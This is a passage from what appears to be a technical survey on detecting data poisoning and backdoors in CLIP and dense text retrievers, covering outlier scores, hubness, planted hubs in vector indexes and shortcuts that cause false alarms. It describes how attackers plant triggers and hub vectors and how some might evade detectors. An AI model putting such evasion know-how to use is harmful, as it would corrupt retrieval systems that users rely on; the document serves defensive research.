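On 480 synthetic datasets, each with one cluster of dimension 8 and another of dimension 2 to 32, all the detectors did equally well when the two dimensions matched. For each extra dimension of difference, the AUC of the k-distance fell almost 0.01 further behind DAO's, because the k-distance tends to flag ordinary points in the higher-dimensional cluster. DAO also tended to do better on 393 real datasets, although its lead correlated only weakly (0.10 to 0.34) with how much the local dimension varied.

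A defender should expect worse results than these. Anderberg and colleagues gave each detector the neighbourhood size between 5 and 100 that produced its highest AUC, and choosing that size requires knowing which examples are outliers. They also removed duplicate records. In a retrieval training set, several queries may share one passage, and a passage with more than $k$ copies has a k-distance of zero, which makes SLOF and DAO divide by zero.

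### Poisoned image–caption pairs in CLIP

Huang and colleagues trained CLIP on CC3M after poisoning about 300 to 3,000 of its roughly three million pairs (0.01% to 0.1%). They scored each example against a random batch of 1,024 instead of the full dataset. For a model with a ResNet-50 image encoder and a patch trigger, the simplified local outlier factor (SLOF) reached an AUC of 99.86%. Existing methods for finding backdoor examples failed on CLIP.

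Detection was weakest, with an AUC of about 70%, for clean-label poisoning of a model with a ViT-B/16 image encoder, a Transformer that processes a picture as a grid of small squares.

If the scores of poisoned and clean examples were normally distributed with equal spread, deleting the highest-scoring 10% of the data would remove about 99.8% of the poison at an AUC of 99.86% and about 30% at an AUC of 70%. Of 3,000 poisoned pairs, roughly 5 would remain in the first case and 2,100 in the second. The first estimate fits the fact that most attacks failed almost completely after Huang and colleagues removed 10% of CC3M and retrained.

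### Why a low poisoning rate helps

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a batch of 1,024 contains about one poisoned example. Its nearest neighbours in the batch are therefore clean, and if training has moved it away from clean data, those neighbours are far away. The full dataset would contain about 3,000 other poisoned examples. If the poisoned examples lie close together, the same example's k-distance would be small and its SLOF close to 1.

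Random batches thus avoid the failure in the example with three poisoned points only while each batch contains few poisoned examples. The table compares this approach with the spectral method, using the earlier illustration of a poisoned group 6 units from the clean mean.

| Setting | Poisoning rate | Poisoned examples per batch of 1,024 | Variance the poisoned group adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, lowest rate | 0.01% | 0.1 | 0.004 |
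| CLIP, highest rate | 0.1% | 1 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive image encoders | 1% | 10 | 0.36 |
| Code search, target word "file" | 6.2% | 63 | 2.1 |
| DPR with grammatical errors | 20% | 205 | 5.8 |

A spectral score works only if the last column is large, while a neighbourhood score works only if the third column is small compared with $k$. With $k = 16$, a neighbourhood score would work best in the first two rows and could fail in the last two if the poisoned examples sit close together. The 1% row lies in between, since a poisoned example there has about nine poisoned neighbours and seven clean ones, and only the clean ones raise its SLOF. If its k-distance were three times that of the clean neighbours, its SLOF would be about 1.9, compared with 3 if all its neighbours were clean.

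A defender facing a higher poisoning rate could increase $k$ or shrink the batch so that the neighbourhood reaches past the poisoned group. At 20%, however, $k$ would have to exceed 200 in a batch of 1,024, so the neighbourhood would cover about a fifth of the batch and would hardly be local.

Sampling also makes the clean data sparser. A batch of 1,024 drawn from three million examples contains about one in 2,930 of them, so a subject with 2,930 clean examples has on average one in the batch. That example may look as isolated as a poisoned one.

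### A backdoor that nobody planted

The 798 near-identical birthday-cake images that Huang and colleagues found in CC3M show the same effect of sampling. Each has 797 near neighbours in the full dataset, but a sampled batch of 1,024 contains 0.27 of the images on average, so a cake image in a batch usually appears without any of the others.

The recovered pattern worked in 92.38% of tests on one model and 98.92% on another. Some caution is reasonable, because researchers can often compute a pattern that fools an unpoisoned network too. But the 798 copies of one caption are a plausible cause in the data, and success on two models makes it less likely that the result was an accident of a single training run.

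An outsider who discovered the cake pattern could exploit it as easily as a planted trigger.

### Why poison stands apart in CLIP and mixes elsewhere

Huang and colleagues' result seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that poisoned images were thoroughly mixed with clean ones after contrastive training. The experiments differ in whether the pairs were mismatched, the poisoning rate, and how the researchers looked for separation.

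Poisoned images can end up in regions with few clean examples, and the most convincing explanation is how the attacker pairs them with captions. In a typical attack on CLIP, the attacker adds a trigger to unrelated images and gives them all the same chosen caption. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) describes the result as a shortcut in which the encoder maps any image with the trigger towards the target caption, whatever the image shows. The encoder has to move such an image far from others with similar content, but it doesn't need to give the image the visual features of the target.

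Clean-label poisoning, which Li and colleagues used, requires much less movement because each image already fits its target. Huang and colleagues' AUC drops from 99.86% to about 70% for clean-label poisoning, which is consistent with this, but the comparison isn't controlled because the two figures came from different image encoders. The missing experiment would train both encoders on both kinds of poison at the same poisoning rate.

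The poisoning rate explains less. Li and colleagues poisoned 1% of the data, at least ten times the rate on CC3M, and the higher rate would make batch-based detection harder. But they computed their entanglement ratio on a sample with as many poisoned images as images of each class, so the overlap they measured does not depend on how often poisoned images appear in a random batch. A lower rate might also change what the encoder learns, but neither study isolates that effect.

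The difference between local and global measures cannot explain the overlap either. Activation clustering splits a whole class once, so it could miss poison that a local detector would find, but the entanglement ratio is already based on nearest neighbours. It uses the neighbours of clean target-class images, while SLOF starts from the suspect example. If the clean images have many poisoned neighbours, those poisoned images must also have clean images nearby, so SLOF should give them ordinary scores.

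Li and colleagues also have evidence from fine-pruning, a defence that switches off the neurons least active on clean data. In networks trained with labels, switching off about 240 neurons removed the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In contrastively trained networks, attack success and accuracy fell together, and removing the backdoor meant switching off almost every neuron. This suggests that the contrastively trained networks used much the same neurons for the trigger and for ordinary content.

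Some attacks on CLIP don't change the encoders. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) deals with prompt tuning, which adapts CLIP by learning the prompt instead of the encoders' weights, so an attacker can put the backdoor in the prompt. Training the prompt doesn't move the triggered images' vectors, so a neighbourhood detector could find them only if the original encoder already gives them unusual vectors.

### What this suggests for text encoders

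As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of the k-distance, SLOF or DAO on a backdoored text-only contrastive encoder. *Text-ADBench* (2025) tests the k-distance and the original local outlier factor on text embeddings, but only for detecting ordinary anomalies, so its results can't show whether a trigger moves a text away from its neighbours.

By analogy with CLIP, the umbrella attack should be easier to detect because its pairs are mismatched. With a rare trigger and a large training set, each batch would contain about one triggered query, and training would have pulled it away from other questions about tulips. Clean-label pairs should be harder to detect, since each triggered query keeps its own topic and is only shifted.

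Suppose that the trigger moves a query sideways by $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 units, the amount an attack needed in the earlier illustration, and that the query's nearest clean neighbours were 3 units away. The distance to them grows from 3 to $\sqrt{9 + 10} \approx 4.4$, a ratio of 1.45. If only one example in 2,930 is sampled and the local dimension is 10, the nearest clean neighbours are further away by a factor of $2{,}930^{1/10} \approx 2.2$, or 6.7 units from the query. The same shift then increases the distance by only 11%, which ordinary variation among clean queries could easily mask. Sampling a batch therefore hides a poisoned query's companions and also makes its shift harder to detect.

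*EcoSafeRAG* (2025), another density method for text, has trouble with a lone planted example, the case that suits SLOF. It clusters the contexts of candidate sentences to find planted passages in retrieval-augmented generation, and it assumes that planted text follows a template, so its contexts vary much less than genuine ones. Because a clustering algorithm may treat a single planted sentence as noise, the method adds bait sentences with a similar structure to make that sentence part of a dense group. The defender has to guess the structure in advance, which seems feasible for a common template but much harder for ordinary Wikipedia passages with a few grammatical mistakes.

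### Testing an image as it arrives

A defender who has only a finished CLIP model can still check incoming images. *Test-Time Poisoned Sample Detection by Exploiting Shallow Malicious Matching in Backdoored CLIP* (Song, Zheng and colleagues, ICLR 2026) describes a way to do this using the captions around an image. An ordinary picture of a dog lies close to the caption the model chooses for it and to other captions with the same meaning. A triggered image lies close to the attacker's caption but far from its rewordings, a pattern called shallow malicious matching.

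Subspace Detection collects variants of the predicted caption and fits a low-dimensional space to their vectors. It then picks the region of that space that best separates ordinary images from triggered ones, and flags images that lie far from that region. According to a third-party summary on Papernotes, the variants are paraphrases, translations and changes of font, and the chosen region lies further from the original caption than the variants do. Moving the region in the opposite direction cut the AUC against a patch trigger from 0.96 to 0.53.

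The same summary reports an average AUC of 0.92 over seven attacks on ImageNet photographs, 0.86 on ImageNet-R and 0.87 on sketches. A test that only paraphrased the caption had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.69. The model was a CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, backdoored on 500,000 CC3M pairs. Because these numbers come from a summary, they deserve less weight than the paper's own tables would.

An earlier detector, BDetCLIP, relies on an observation that seems to conflict with Song and colleagues' finding that triggered images are very sensitive to rewording. *Test-Time Multimodal Backdoor Detection by Contrastive Prompting* reports that the vectors of triggered images are insensitive to both benign and malignant changes in the text describing a class. Both findings could hold if the backdoor depends on particular words. Changes that keep those words would make little difference, while a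 translation or paraphrase that replaces them would break the match.

A search operator could adapt the idea by rewording the top passage for a query and checking whether the query still scores highly against the new version. Rewording should weaken a match that depends on grammatical errors in the passage more than it weakens a genuine match. Nobody appears to have tried this on a retriever. It would require encoding several new passages for each query, or storing several vectors for every passage in the index. An attacker could also prepare for it by pairing the trigger with many rewordings of the target passage during training, so that the backdoor no longer depends on one wording.

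## Natural hubs as a cause of false alarms

An attacker who wants one planted passage to turn up in many different searches has to make its embedding a hub, a vector that is among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others. Several detectors therefore look for hubs. But clean text collections have hubs too, and a detector that can't tell natural hubs from planted ones will flag passages that users often need.

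### Counting how often a passage is retrieved

The usual measure is the k-occurrence, $N_k(x)$, the number of other points that have $x$ among their $k$ nearest neighbours. For a retriever, it is more useful to count queries than other points. If 1,000 queries each return 10 results from a collection of 10,000 passages, there are 10,000 places to fill, and the average passage fills one. If the retriever picked passages at random, the most frequently returned one would fill about six or seven places, so a passage that fills 50 is a hub.

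The number of places is fixed, so each place that a hub takes is lost to some other passage. A collection with strong hubs therefore also has many "antihubs", which few or no queries retrieve. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, summarise the imbalance by the skewness of the counts:

$$S_{N_k} = \frac{E\left[(N_k - \mu)^3\right]}{\sigma^3}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $N_k$. The skewness is zero if the counts are spread symmetrically around the mean, and grows when a few points have very high counts. Random picking gives a skewness of about 0.3 if the average count is 10, and about 1 if it is 1, so values from experiments with different averages are hard to compare.

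### Why hubs arise without an attacker

Radovanović and colleagues generated 10,000 random points with independent, normally distributed coordinates and counted how often each was among another point's five nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance.

| Dimensions | Skewness of the counts | Correlation between count and distance from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | −0.05 |
| 20 | 2.06 | −0.88 |
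| 100 | 19.21 | −0.87 |

In three dimensions, a point's position hardly affects how often it appears among other points' nearest neighbors, but in 20 or more dimensions, the points closest to the mean of the data become hubs.

This happens because distances concentrate. In $d$ dimensions, the average distance of such points from the mean is about $\sqrt{d}$, but the standard deviation of that distance stays near 0.7 as $d$ grows. With 768 dimensions, nearly all points lie in a thin shell about 27.7 units from the mean. A point two standard deviations closer in, at 26.3, is on average 38.2 units from the other points, while a typical point is 39.2 units from them. This one-unit gap matters because the distances from any one point to the others have a standard deviation of only about 0.9. By a rough calculation with 10,000 points and $k = 10$, the point closer to the mean appears in about 80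 neighbour lists and the typical point in about one.

Real embeddings are less extreme, because their coordinates depend on one another and topics form clusters. Across 50 real datasets, Radovanović and colleagues found that skewness correlated more strongly with the number of directions in which the data really vary (rank correlation 0.80) than with the number of coordinates (0.62). The hubs usually lay near the centre of their own cluster rather than the centre of the whole dataset.

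### Hubness in text encoders

Nielsen and Hansen (2023), in *Hubness Reduction Improves Sentence-BERT Semantic Spaces*, measured hubness in four published Sentence-BERT models, BERT-type networks trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. With $k = 10$, the skewness was between 6.6 and 11.5 on 20 Newsgroups, a collection of old forum posts, and about 2 on news articles and on questions from Yahoo Answers. The models' training data included Yahoo Answers, which Nielsen and Hansen suggest lowers hubness on that dataset.

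Some of the largest hubs on 20 Newsgroups contained no text. The collection has 268 entries that are empty or contain only spaces. Ten of them each appeared in more than 100 neighbour lists, while 252 appeared in none. Tied distances may explain this. If all the blank entries have the same vector, each has 267 neighbours at distance zero, and a search that breaks ties by position will return the same ten every time. Those ten would then be hubs mainly for other blank entries and could account for a good part of the high skewness.

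Later measurements also vary widely. *Are we describing the same sound?* (2024) reports a skewness above 1 for several text encoders on descriptions of piano playing, with the BGE encoder a clear exception. *HypRAG* (2026) reports a skewness of 141 for one model on 100,000 MS MARCO passages when it represented each text by the vector of a special first token. The 6,980 test queries retrieved ten passages each, but together they retrieved only about 2,550 different passages and missed the other 97.45%. Random retrieval would have missed about half. The model places texts in a curved (hyperbolic) space, so a BERT retriever that uses the same token, such as DPR, may not behave this way.

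### How the detectors treat a hub

The spectral signatures method gives low scores to vectors near the mean. It therefore rarely raises false alarms on central hubs, but it would also miss a passage that an attacker placed at the centre. A hub in the middle of a distant topic cluster gets about the same score as the rest of that cluster.

The k-distance and SLOF also give central hubs low scores, and the clean points they falsely flag are antihubs. Radovanović and colleagues found that points with very low counts tend to have a high k-distance, so rarely retrieved clean passages look like outliers under this measure.

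Activation clustering is more likely to flag groups of hubs that resemble one another. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 clean training passages open with the same legal notice, which moves their vectors 6 units from the rest. These numbers match the earlier worked example with 5% poison, so k-means would isolate the 50 passages and the spectral score would rank them highest. The vectors alone don't show whether an attacker or a website template produced the group, but a person could tell by reading a few of the passages.

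The choice of similarity score changes which passages become hubs. With a dot product, a passage with a long vector can outrank one with a higher cosine similarity to the query. For a query vector of length 1, a passage vector of length 12 with a cosine of 0.6 scores 7.2, while one of length 10 with a cosine of 0.7 scores 7.0. Hubs in a dot-product retriever such as DPR may therefore lie far from the mean and get high spectral scores, so the detector that ignores central hubs could still flag them. Nobody appears to have measured how often this happens.

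Cosine similarity ignores vector length, so longer vectors gain no advantage. *Down with the Hierarchy* (2024) counted how often searches visit each entry of a vector index. Under Euclidean distance, the counts became more skewed as the dimension grew, but under cosine distance there was no dramatic skew even at 1,024 or 1,536 dimensions. Some hubs remain because the vectors of many text encoders cluster around a common direction, and passages close to that direction are more likely to be retrieved.

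### Natural hubs and planted hubs

Planted hubs can be far larger than natural ones. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) searched 5,000 pictures with 25,000 captions. The most popular ordinary picture was the top result for 102 captions, about 20 times the average of 5. A picture they had altered using only 100 of the captions was the top result for more than 21,000.

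Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, offer a geometric explanation for text. The space around the centre of a collection is nearly empty, so no natural passage is as close to the others as a vector that an attacker places exactly at the centre. They embedded up to 100,000 passages with three BGE encoders and tested whether the centre was closer to each passage than any other passage was. For the largest collection, this held for between 39% and 66% of passages under Euclidean distance. For the centres of small clusters of about 100 passages, where an attacker can also place vectors, it held for more than 84%.

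### Scanners for vector indexes

Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *When Global Gating Is Enough*, test each document before it enters the index. Their gate keeps a set of test queries and records, for each one, the similarity score $\tau_j$ of its tenth-best result. A new document $d$ gets the score

$$h(d) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\langle d, q_j\rangle > \tau_j\right]$$

which is the share of the $M$ test queries for which it would enter the top ten. They set the threshold so that the gate stopped 1% of a separate set of 5,000 random documents. With 5,571 test queries and 100,000 documents on finance and medicine, the results were:

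| Clean documents | Share the gate stopped |
|---|---|
| Random documents | 1.2% |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% |
| Simple English Wikipedia passages from outside the collection | 0% |
| Natural hubs (the 1% with the highest counts) | 86.2% |

The gate also stopped every planted hub in the main test. A general overview is no more likely to be a hub than a random document, so the false alarms come more from geometry than from breadth of subject. If the rate for random documents holds for the whole collection, the gate would stop about 1,200 clean documents, and 862 of them would be natural hubs. The gate stopped 94% of the natural hubs in a second collection of web and encyclopedia text.

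A higher threshold would probably have avoided most of these false alarms. The threshold used corresponds to appearing in the top ten for about 4 of the 5,571 queries. The median natural hub would do so for about 6 queries, and 99% of natural hubs for at most about 16. The planted hubs in the main test, each aimed at a single topic, appeared for an average of 6.6% of queries, or about 370. Pathak and Sharma argue that the overlap between natural and planted hubs is not a matter of tuning, and their argument has some merit for quieter attacks. When they optimised the hubs to be less visible outside their topic, the hubs still appeared for a quarter of the queries on that topic, but the gate missed 7.5% of them even at the low threshold and would miss more at a higher one.

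They recommend checking where a suspicious document came from. But rejecting every document from an untrusted source would keep false alarms at 1% only if the operator already trusted 99% of clean sources.

Scanners can also examine an index that already exists. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from Cisco that runs thousands of sample queries, counts how often each item is returned and gives each item a combined score. The score draws on how far the item's hit rate is from the median and how evenly its hits are spread over unrelated groups of queries. In a set of about 5,000 food photographs with 10 planted hubs, the 10 highest scores included 9 of the hubs. The 20 highest included all 10, along with 10 clean photographs, or about 0.2% of the clean ones. In a financial text collection with 5 planted hubs, the hubs had the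 five highest scores.

Habler and colleagues also scanned a million MS MARCO passages with no hubs planted among them. The 99.9th percentile of the scores was 5.0 and every score was below 10, so a threshold of 10 would have raised no false alarms. Planted hubs scored 13 to 17 in their other tests, but those tests used collections of about 5,000 items, so we don't know from them what a hub planted among the million passages would score.

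Natural hubs can also outrank planted ones. Another test included 15 harmless hubs that matched many topics and 10 planted hubs aimed at one topic. The 10 highest scores all belonged to harmless hubs, so recall was 0%, although the AUC was 0.995. When Habler and colleagues repeated the scan with queries on the target topic alone, recall was 100%.

Counting also becomes less informative as the share of planted items grows, because the same places are divided among more of them. If 2% of the items filled every place, each would have 50 times the average count, but at 30% only 3.3 times. With CodeBERT embeddings of code, the AUC was 1.00 when at most 2% of the items were planted, 0.76 at 10% and 0.62 at 30%.

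Li, Zhou and colleagues tried a simpler filter on vectors placed at cluster centres. They used 1% of the stored vectors as queries, counted how often each vector appeared among the results, and removed any whose count was more than twice the median non-zero count. On clean collections, this removed only 0.08% to 0.13% of the vectors. On HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the filter cut planted vectors from 94% to 1% of the top ten results. On Natural Questions, it cut them only from 83% to 32%, which the researchers attribute to more natural hubs in that dataset.

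### Reducing hubness and its cost to clean search

A defender can instead transform the vectors so that no position has such an advantage. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested four such methods against their attack. The table gives the results for Natural Questions with the Contriever encoder. The last column compares searches of the clean collection before and after the transformation.

| Method | Planted share of top ten | Original top ten kept |
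|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 100% |
| Rescale each coordinate to equal spread (ZN) | 68.7% | 87.5% |
| Subtract the mean, then scale to length one (CL2) | 10.0% | 66.8% |
| Spread all vectors over a sphere (noHub) | 47.3% | 10.4% |
| Remove each query's pull towards its neighbours' centre (TCPR) | 0.1% | 1.3% |

The last column counts every change from the original results as a loss, but some changes may be improvements. When Nielsen and Hansen reduced hubness on 20 Newsgroups, the skewness of one model fell from 11.5 to 2.0, and the error rate of a nearest-neighbour classifier fell from 29.5% to 27.2%. On the two datasets where skewness was already about 2, the error rate hardly changed. However, a method that keeps only 1% of the original results has almost certainly ruined the search.

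Milder corrections leave the largest hubs in place. *MINER* (2026) applied CSLS, which lowers an item's scores if it is close to many others, to a search over 3,248 pictures. The skewness fell from 2.35 to 1.80, but the most popular picture still appeared in 182 top-ten lists, down from 212. An even spread would put each picture in 25 lists. Zhang and colleagues found that methods for reducing natural hubness don't stop planted hubs that target one concept.

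### Hubs that appear only for triggered queries

A backdoored retriever can have a passage that is a hub for triggered queries and an antihub for all others. In the umbrella example, the retriever might return the umbrella passage for none of 1,000 ordinary queries and for all of 1,000 queries containing "quillop". A natural hub would have a similar count in both sets, because its position depends on the shape of the whole collection. Comparing the two counts would easily distinguish the backdoored passage from a natural hub, but the defender would have to know the trigger.

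Li, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned an encoder so that putting "@@@" in a text gave it nearly the same vector as putting "apple pie" there. They then added "@@@" to some randomly chosen texts and stored them in the index. For 50 queries containing "apple pie", these records filled between 23% and 41% of the top ten places, depending on the dataset. For 1,000 other queries, they filled at most 0.02%, so a scan with ordinary queries would rank them among the least suspicious records in the index.

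In that attack, the trigger was in the stored records and the queries were ordinary, so a scan limited to cooking questions might find those records, as Habler and colleagues' scan by topic did. When the trigger is in the query, scanning by topic helps only if some of the sample queries happen to contain the trigger. An attacker can also spread the attack over many passages, as Long and colleagues did by planting 10,000 for DPR. Even for questions with errors, few of those passages would be retrieved often enough to count as hubs.

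The operator's search log may be the best source of triggered queries. A passage that had almost no hits for months and then appears for queries on unrelated subjects would be suspicious. A news event can also make an old passage suddenly popular, but the new queries would mostly share a subject. This check is untested, and it can only work after the first triggered searches have returned the planted passage.

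## Lexical overlap and other learned shortcuts as causes of false alarms

Hubs come from the geometry of an embedding space. Clean encoders also learn shortcuts from their training data, and a detector can mistake their effects for a backdoor. A shortcut is a surface feature that predicts the right answer in most training examples, so the network relies on it. In retrievers, the best-studied shortcut is lexical overlap, the words that a query and a passage share.

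### How shared words become a signal of relevance

A passage that answers "how long do tulips bloom" will almost always contain the word "tulips", and few of the in-batch negatives will. The encoder can therefore remove most of its loss by matching words, without learning to tell whether a passage gives a length of time. Hard negatives chosen with BM25 weaken this shortcut because they contain the query's words too.

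In *What Are You Token About?*, Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) examined how strongly DPR's vectors encode the words that a question and its passage share. They passed the vectors through BERT's output layer, which DPR's training leaves unchanged and which turns a vector into a probability for every word in BERT's vocabulary. Of the shared words, 63% were among the top 20 for the question's vector and 53% among the top 20 for the passage's. For BERT before DPR's training, the figures were 16% and 8%, so contrastive training produced most of this emphasis. DPR's training already includes a BM25 negative, which evidently isn't enough to prevent it.

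The vectors also contain words that the two texts don't share. For a question about how many judges sit on the Supreme Court, the top words included "nine", the answer. This can also become a shortcut. In *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models*, Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2026) compared passages that differed only in the answer they mentioned. Eight retrievers tended to score a passage higher if a word-prediction layer rated its answer as more likely, even when the passage described the wrong relation.

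More accurate encoders may depend less on shared words. *What the Query Remembers* (2026) compared nine dense encoders on a collection of classical Arabic poetry and found a correlation of −0.73 between accuracy and the influence of word overlap. A second poetry collection did not show this pattern, so the evidence is thin.

### Controlled tests of dense retrievers

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores of paired documents that differed in one surface feature. The documents came from Re-DocRED, a set of Wikipedia articles with facts marked by annotators, such as who published a video game. A fixed template turned each fact into a question, and only one sentence in the article contained both the subject and the answer. Each test used 250 questions.

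In the literal-match test, the question used the short form of a name. One document used the same form ("Seyhun") and the other a longer form ("Houshang Seyhoun"). Other tests compared the answer sentence alone with the same sentence followed by more of the article, or put the sentence at the start of one document and the end of the other. Both documents in each pair contained the answer, but the retrievers gave higher scores to the literal match, the shorter document and the document with the earlier answer. They also gave higher scores to documents that repeated the subject's name.

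Fayyaz and colleagues then combined several of these features in a pair of documents. One repeated the name but left out the answer, and the other contained the answer sentence with four unrelated sentences on each side. The table shows how often each retriever preferred the document with the answer, next to its result on an ordinary search test.

| Retriever | Relevant passages found in top ten, Natural Questions | Literal-match t-statistic | Preferred the document with the answer |
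|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon RoBERTa | 75% | 17.2 | 0.8% |
| Dragon+ | 74% | 16.6 | 1.2% |
| COCO-DR | 71% | 13.3 | 2.4% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned | 71% | 14.3 | 0.8% |
| RetroMAE | 68% | 13.7 | 0.4% |
| Contriever | 41% | 13.3 | 0.4% |

The t-statistic is the average difference in score divided by its standard error, and values above 1.97 are statistically significant. It grows with the number of questions, so dividing it by $\sqrt{250} \approx 15.8$ better measures the size of the effect. The values in the table correspond to differences of 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. If the differences are normally distributed, the retrievers scored the literal match higher for about 80% to 86% of the questions.

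The last column shows that repeating a name can move a text close to a question it doesn't answer, as a trigger does. The test was deliberately harsh because eight of the nine sentences in the correct document were about something else. The results therefore don't show how often retrievers fail in normal use.

### Which shortcuts can form a suspicious group

Spectral signatures and activation clustering react to groups of examples that shift in the same direction. Word matching in general does not produce such a group, because a match on "tulips" shifts a pair in a different direction from a match on "tax". A group forms when many pairs share a feature, such as the legal notice in the earlier example or a fixed way of asking a question.

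Overlap can cause a different kind of false alarm if the defender scores the difference between the query's vector and the passage's. Pairs that share few words probably have vectors that are further apart. The detector would then tend to flag the pairs that teach an encoder to go beyond word matching, such as the "bad guy" question and the passage about a "villain".

### A cluster made by a question template

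Suppose a clean training set has 10,000 pairs, and its makers generated 600 of them from a database of biographies, always with the question "Where was X born?". As in the earlier examples, the query vectors have a variance of 2 along one topic axis and 1 in every other direction. Suppose also that the shared wording moves the 600 queries 6 units from the rest. The template then adds

$$0.06 \times 0.94 \times 36 \approx 2.03$$

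to the variance along its own axis, for a total of 3.03. This exceeds the topic axis, so the top singular vector points at the template. Template queries get an average spectral score of about 33, compared with 1.1 for the others. If the defender allows for 100 poisoned pairs, the method removes the 150 highest-scoring pairs, and practically all of them come from the template.

Activation clustering also separates the template examples from the rest, because that split reduces the total squared distance by 2.03 per example, while splitting along the topic axis reduces it by only about 1.3. The smaller cluster holds 6% of the data, which looks like poison. By a rough calculation, the silhouette score in ten dimensions would be about 0.4, while no poisoned class in the original activation clustering experiments scored above 0.33.

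The template could also hide a real attack, as the two kinds of scene did earlier, because both methods would pick out the template before 100 poisoned pairs 6 units away in another direction.

The 6-unit shift is an assumption, but question patterns affect what encoders learn. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues found that dense retrievers generalise only to common entities unless the question pattern appeared in training. Deleting the 600 pairs could therefore make the retriever worse at finding the birthplaces of little-known people.

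### Natural backdoors in normally trained models

Some clean models also respond to triggers that nobody planted. For *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), Tao, Wang and colleagues searched 56 downloaded, normally trained models for fixed changes to the input that cause misclassification. They found 315 of these natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In one image classifier, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the chosen label for 93.8% of 50,000 test images.

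Natural backdoors seem to come mainly from the training data. Tao and colleagues constructed triggers with three networks trained on CIFAR-10, then tried them on other networks trained on the same images. Most of the triggers worked more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The natural backdoor in CLIP also came from its training data, which repeated the birthday-cake caption.

Tao and colleagues then ran activation clustering on ImageNet classifiers. They computed silhouette scores for sets of clean images and sets that also contained images with a natural trigger. The scores overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than the sets with triggered images. They explain that natural triggers use features that the network learned normally, so triggered images are hard to separate from clean ones. A threshold low enough to catch these triggers would raise many false alarms.

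This experiment used triggered test images, as the training data contained no poison to find. It also provides little evidence about text encoders. Tao and colleagues also studied 14 text classifiers and found triggers of at most ten words that worked more than 80% of the time. In one model, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the label of 90% of film reviews. But they did not report silhouette scores for the text models, none of which was a retriever. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) found that detection methods that work on images often fail on language. Their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* describes a US government research programme on backdoors.

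Text encoders have at least one known weakness of this kind. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, found 868 "sticky tokens", which are words or word fragments, in 40 published text-embedding models. Repeating one of these tokens in a sentence pulls that sentence's similarity with others towards a fixed value. In Sentence-T5, repeating the Romanian word "lucrarea" makes a sentence look more similar to an unrelated one. In some models, inserting sticky tokens cut search accuracy on one dataset by more than half. Unlike a backdoor trigger, sticky tokens don't direct a query to a chosen passage.

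### Triggers that are also ordinary features

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can tell a trigger from a natural feature without making assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and left the labels unchanged. The trained network then tended to label other pictures containing a hat as cats. A photo collection could plausibly contain some cats in hats without any attacker.

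Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding one training example with that feature changes the model's output on other examples that have it. They reason that if a natural feature is stronger than the trigger, an attacker could use that feature instead, so it is reasonable to flag it first. For a retriever, however, the strongest feature might be a useful one, such as a product name.

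Suppose a company trains a retriever on its support pages, and 300 pairs concern a coffee machine with an invented name. The name appears in both the query and the passage in these pairs and almost nowhere else. The loss does not distinguish this from the clean-label attack with "quillop" in both texts. The passages here really are about the machine, but only the meaning of the texts separates the two cases.

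Grammatical errors cause the same problem. Even clean retrievers respond to writing style, and *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) describes earlier findings that they favour formal text. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs are poisoned with grammatical errors, and another 200 are clean but contain errors made by people learning English. A detector that caught every query with errors would flag 300 pairs, two-thirds of them clean. Deleting them would also remove examples that teach the retriever to serve those users.

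Grammatical errors on both sides of a pair are stronger evidence of poisoning than errors on one side. If 2% of clean queries and 2% of clean passages contain such errors independently, only about 4 clean pairs in 10,000 would have them on both sides, compared with 100 poisoned pairs. A defender who suspected grammar could count such pairs. In discussion forum data, though, clean questions and answers might often both contain errors.

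### Controls that separate a shortcut from a planted backdoor

A defender can rank each flagged pair among trusted pairs that share about as many words. If the "villain" pair has an extreme score in the whole dataset but an ordinary one among pairs with no shared words, low overlap explains the alarm. The umbrella pairs also share no words, but the backdoor may make their vectors unusually close for such pairs, so the defender should check both ends of the ranking.

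Fayyaz and colleagues used matched documents to measure biases, but nobody appears to have used matching to check a poison detector's alarms. Counting shared words may also be too crude. On one of the poetry collections in *What the Query Remembers*, similarity scores from a separate embedding model predicted changes in search success better than word overlap did for every dense encoder.

**Training a second encoder on trusted data.** The earlier comparison between a suspect and a trusted encoder also applies to clusters, since a cluster that appears in both is more likely to come from ordinary variation. But the comparison can mislead in both directions. For example, a clean encoder may group texts containing "quillop" because the word is odd, so a cluster found in both encoders can still come from a backdoor. The defender should therefore also compare how far the group has moved in each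 encoder, relative to the ordinary spread.

A harmless cluster can disappear if the trusted data doesn't teach the same shortcut. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) fine-tuned eight base models on passages with the evidence at the beginning, middle or end. Each retriever came to favour the position it was trained on, while training on evenly distributed evidence produced a much weaker preference for any position. The trusted data therefore needs similar question templates, passage lengths and answer positions to the suspect data. The experiment involved no backdoors, and the control remains untested on a poisoned retriever.

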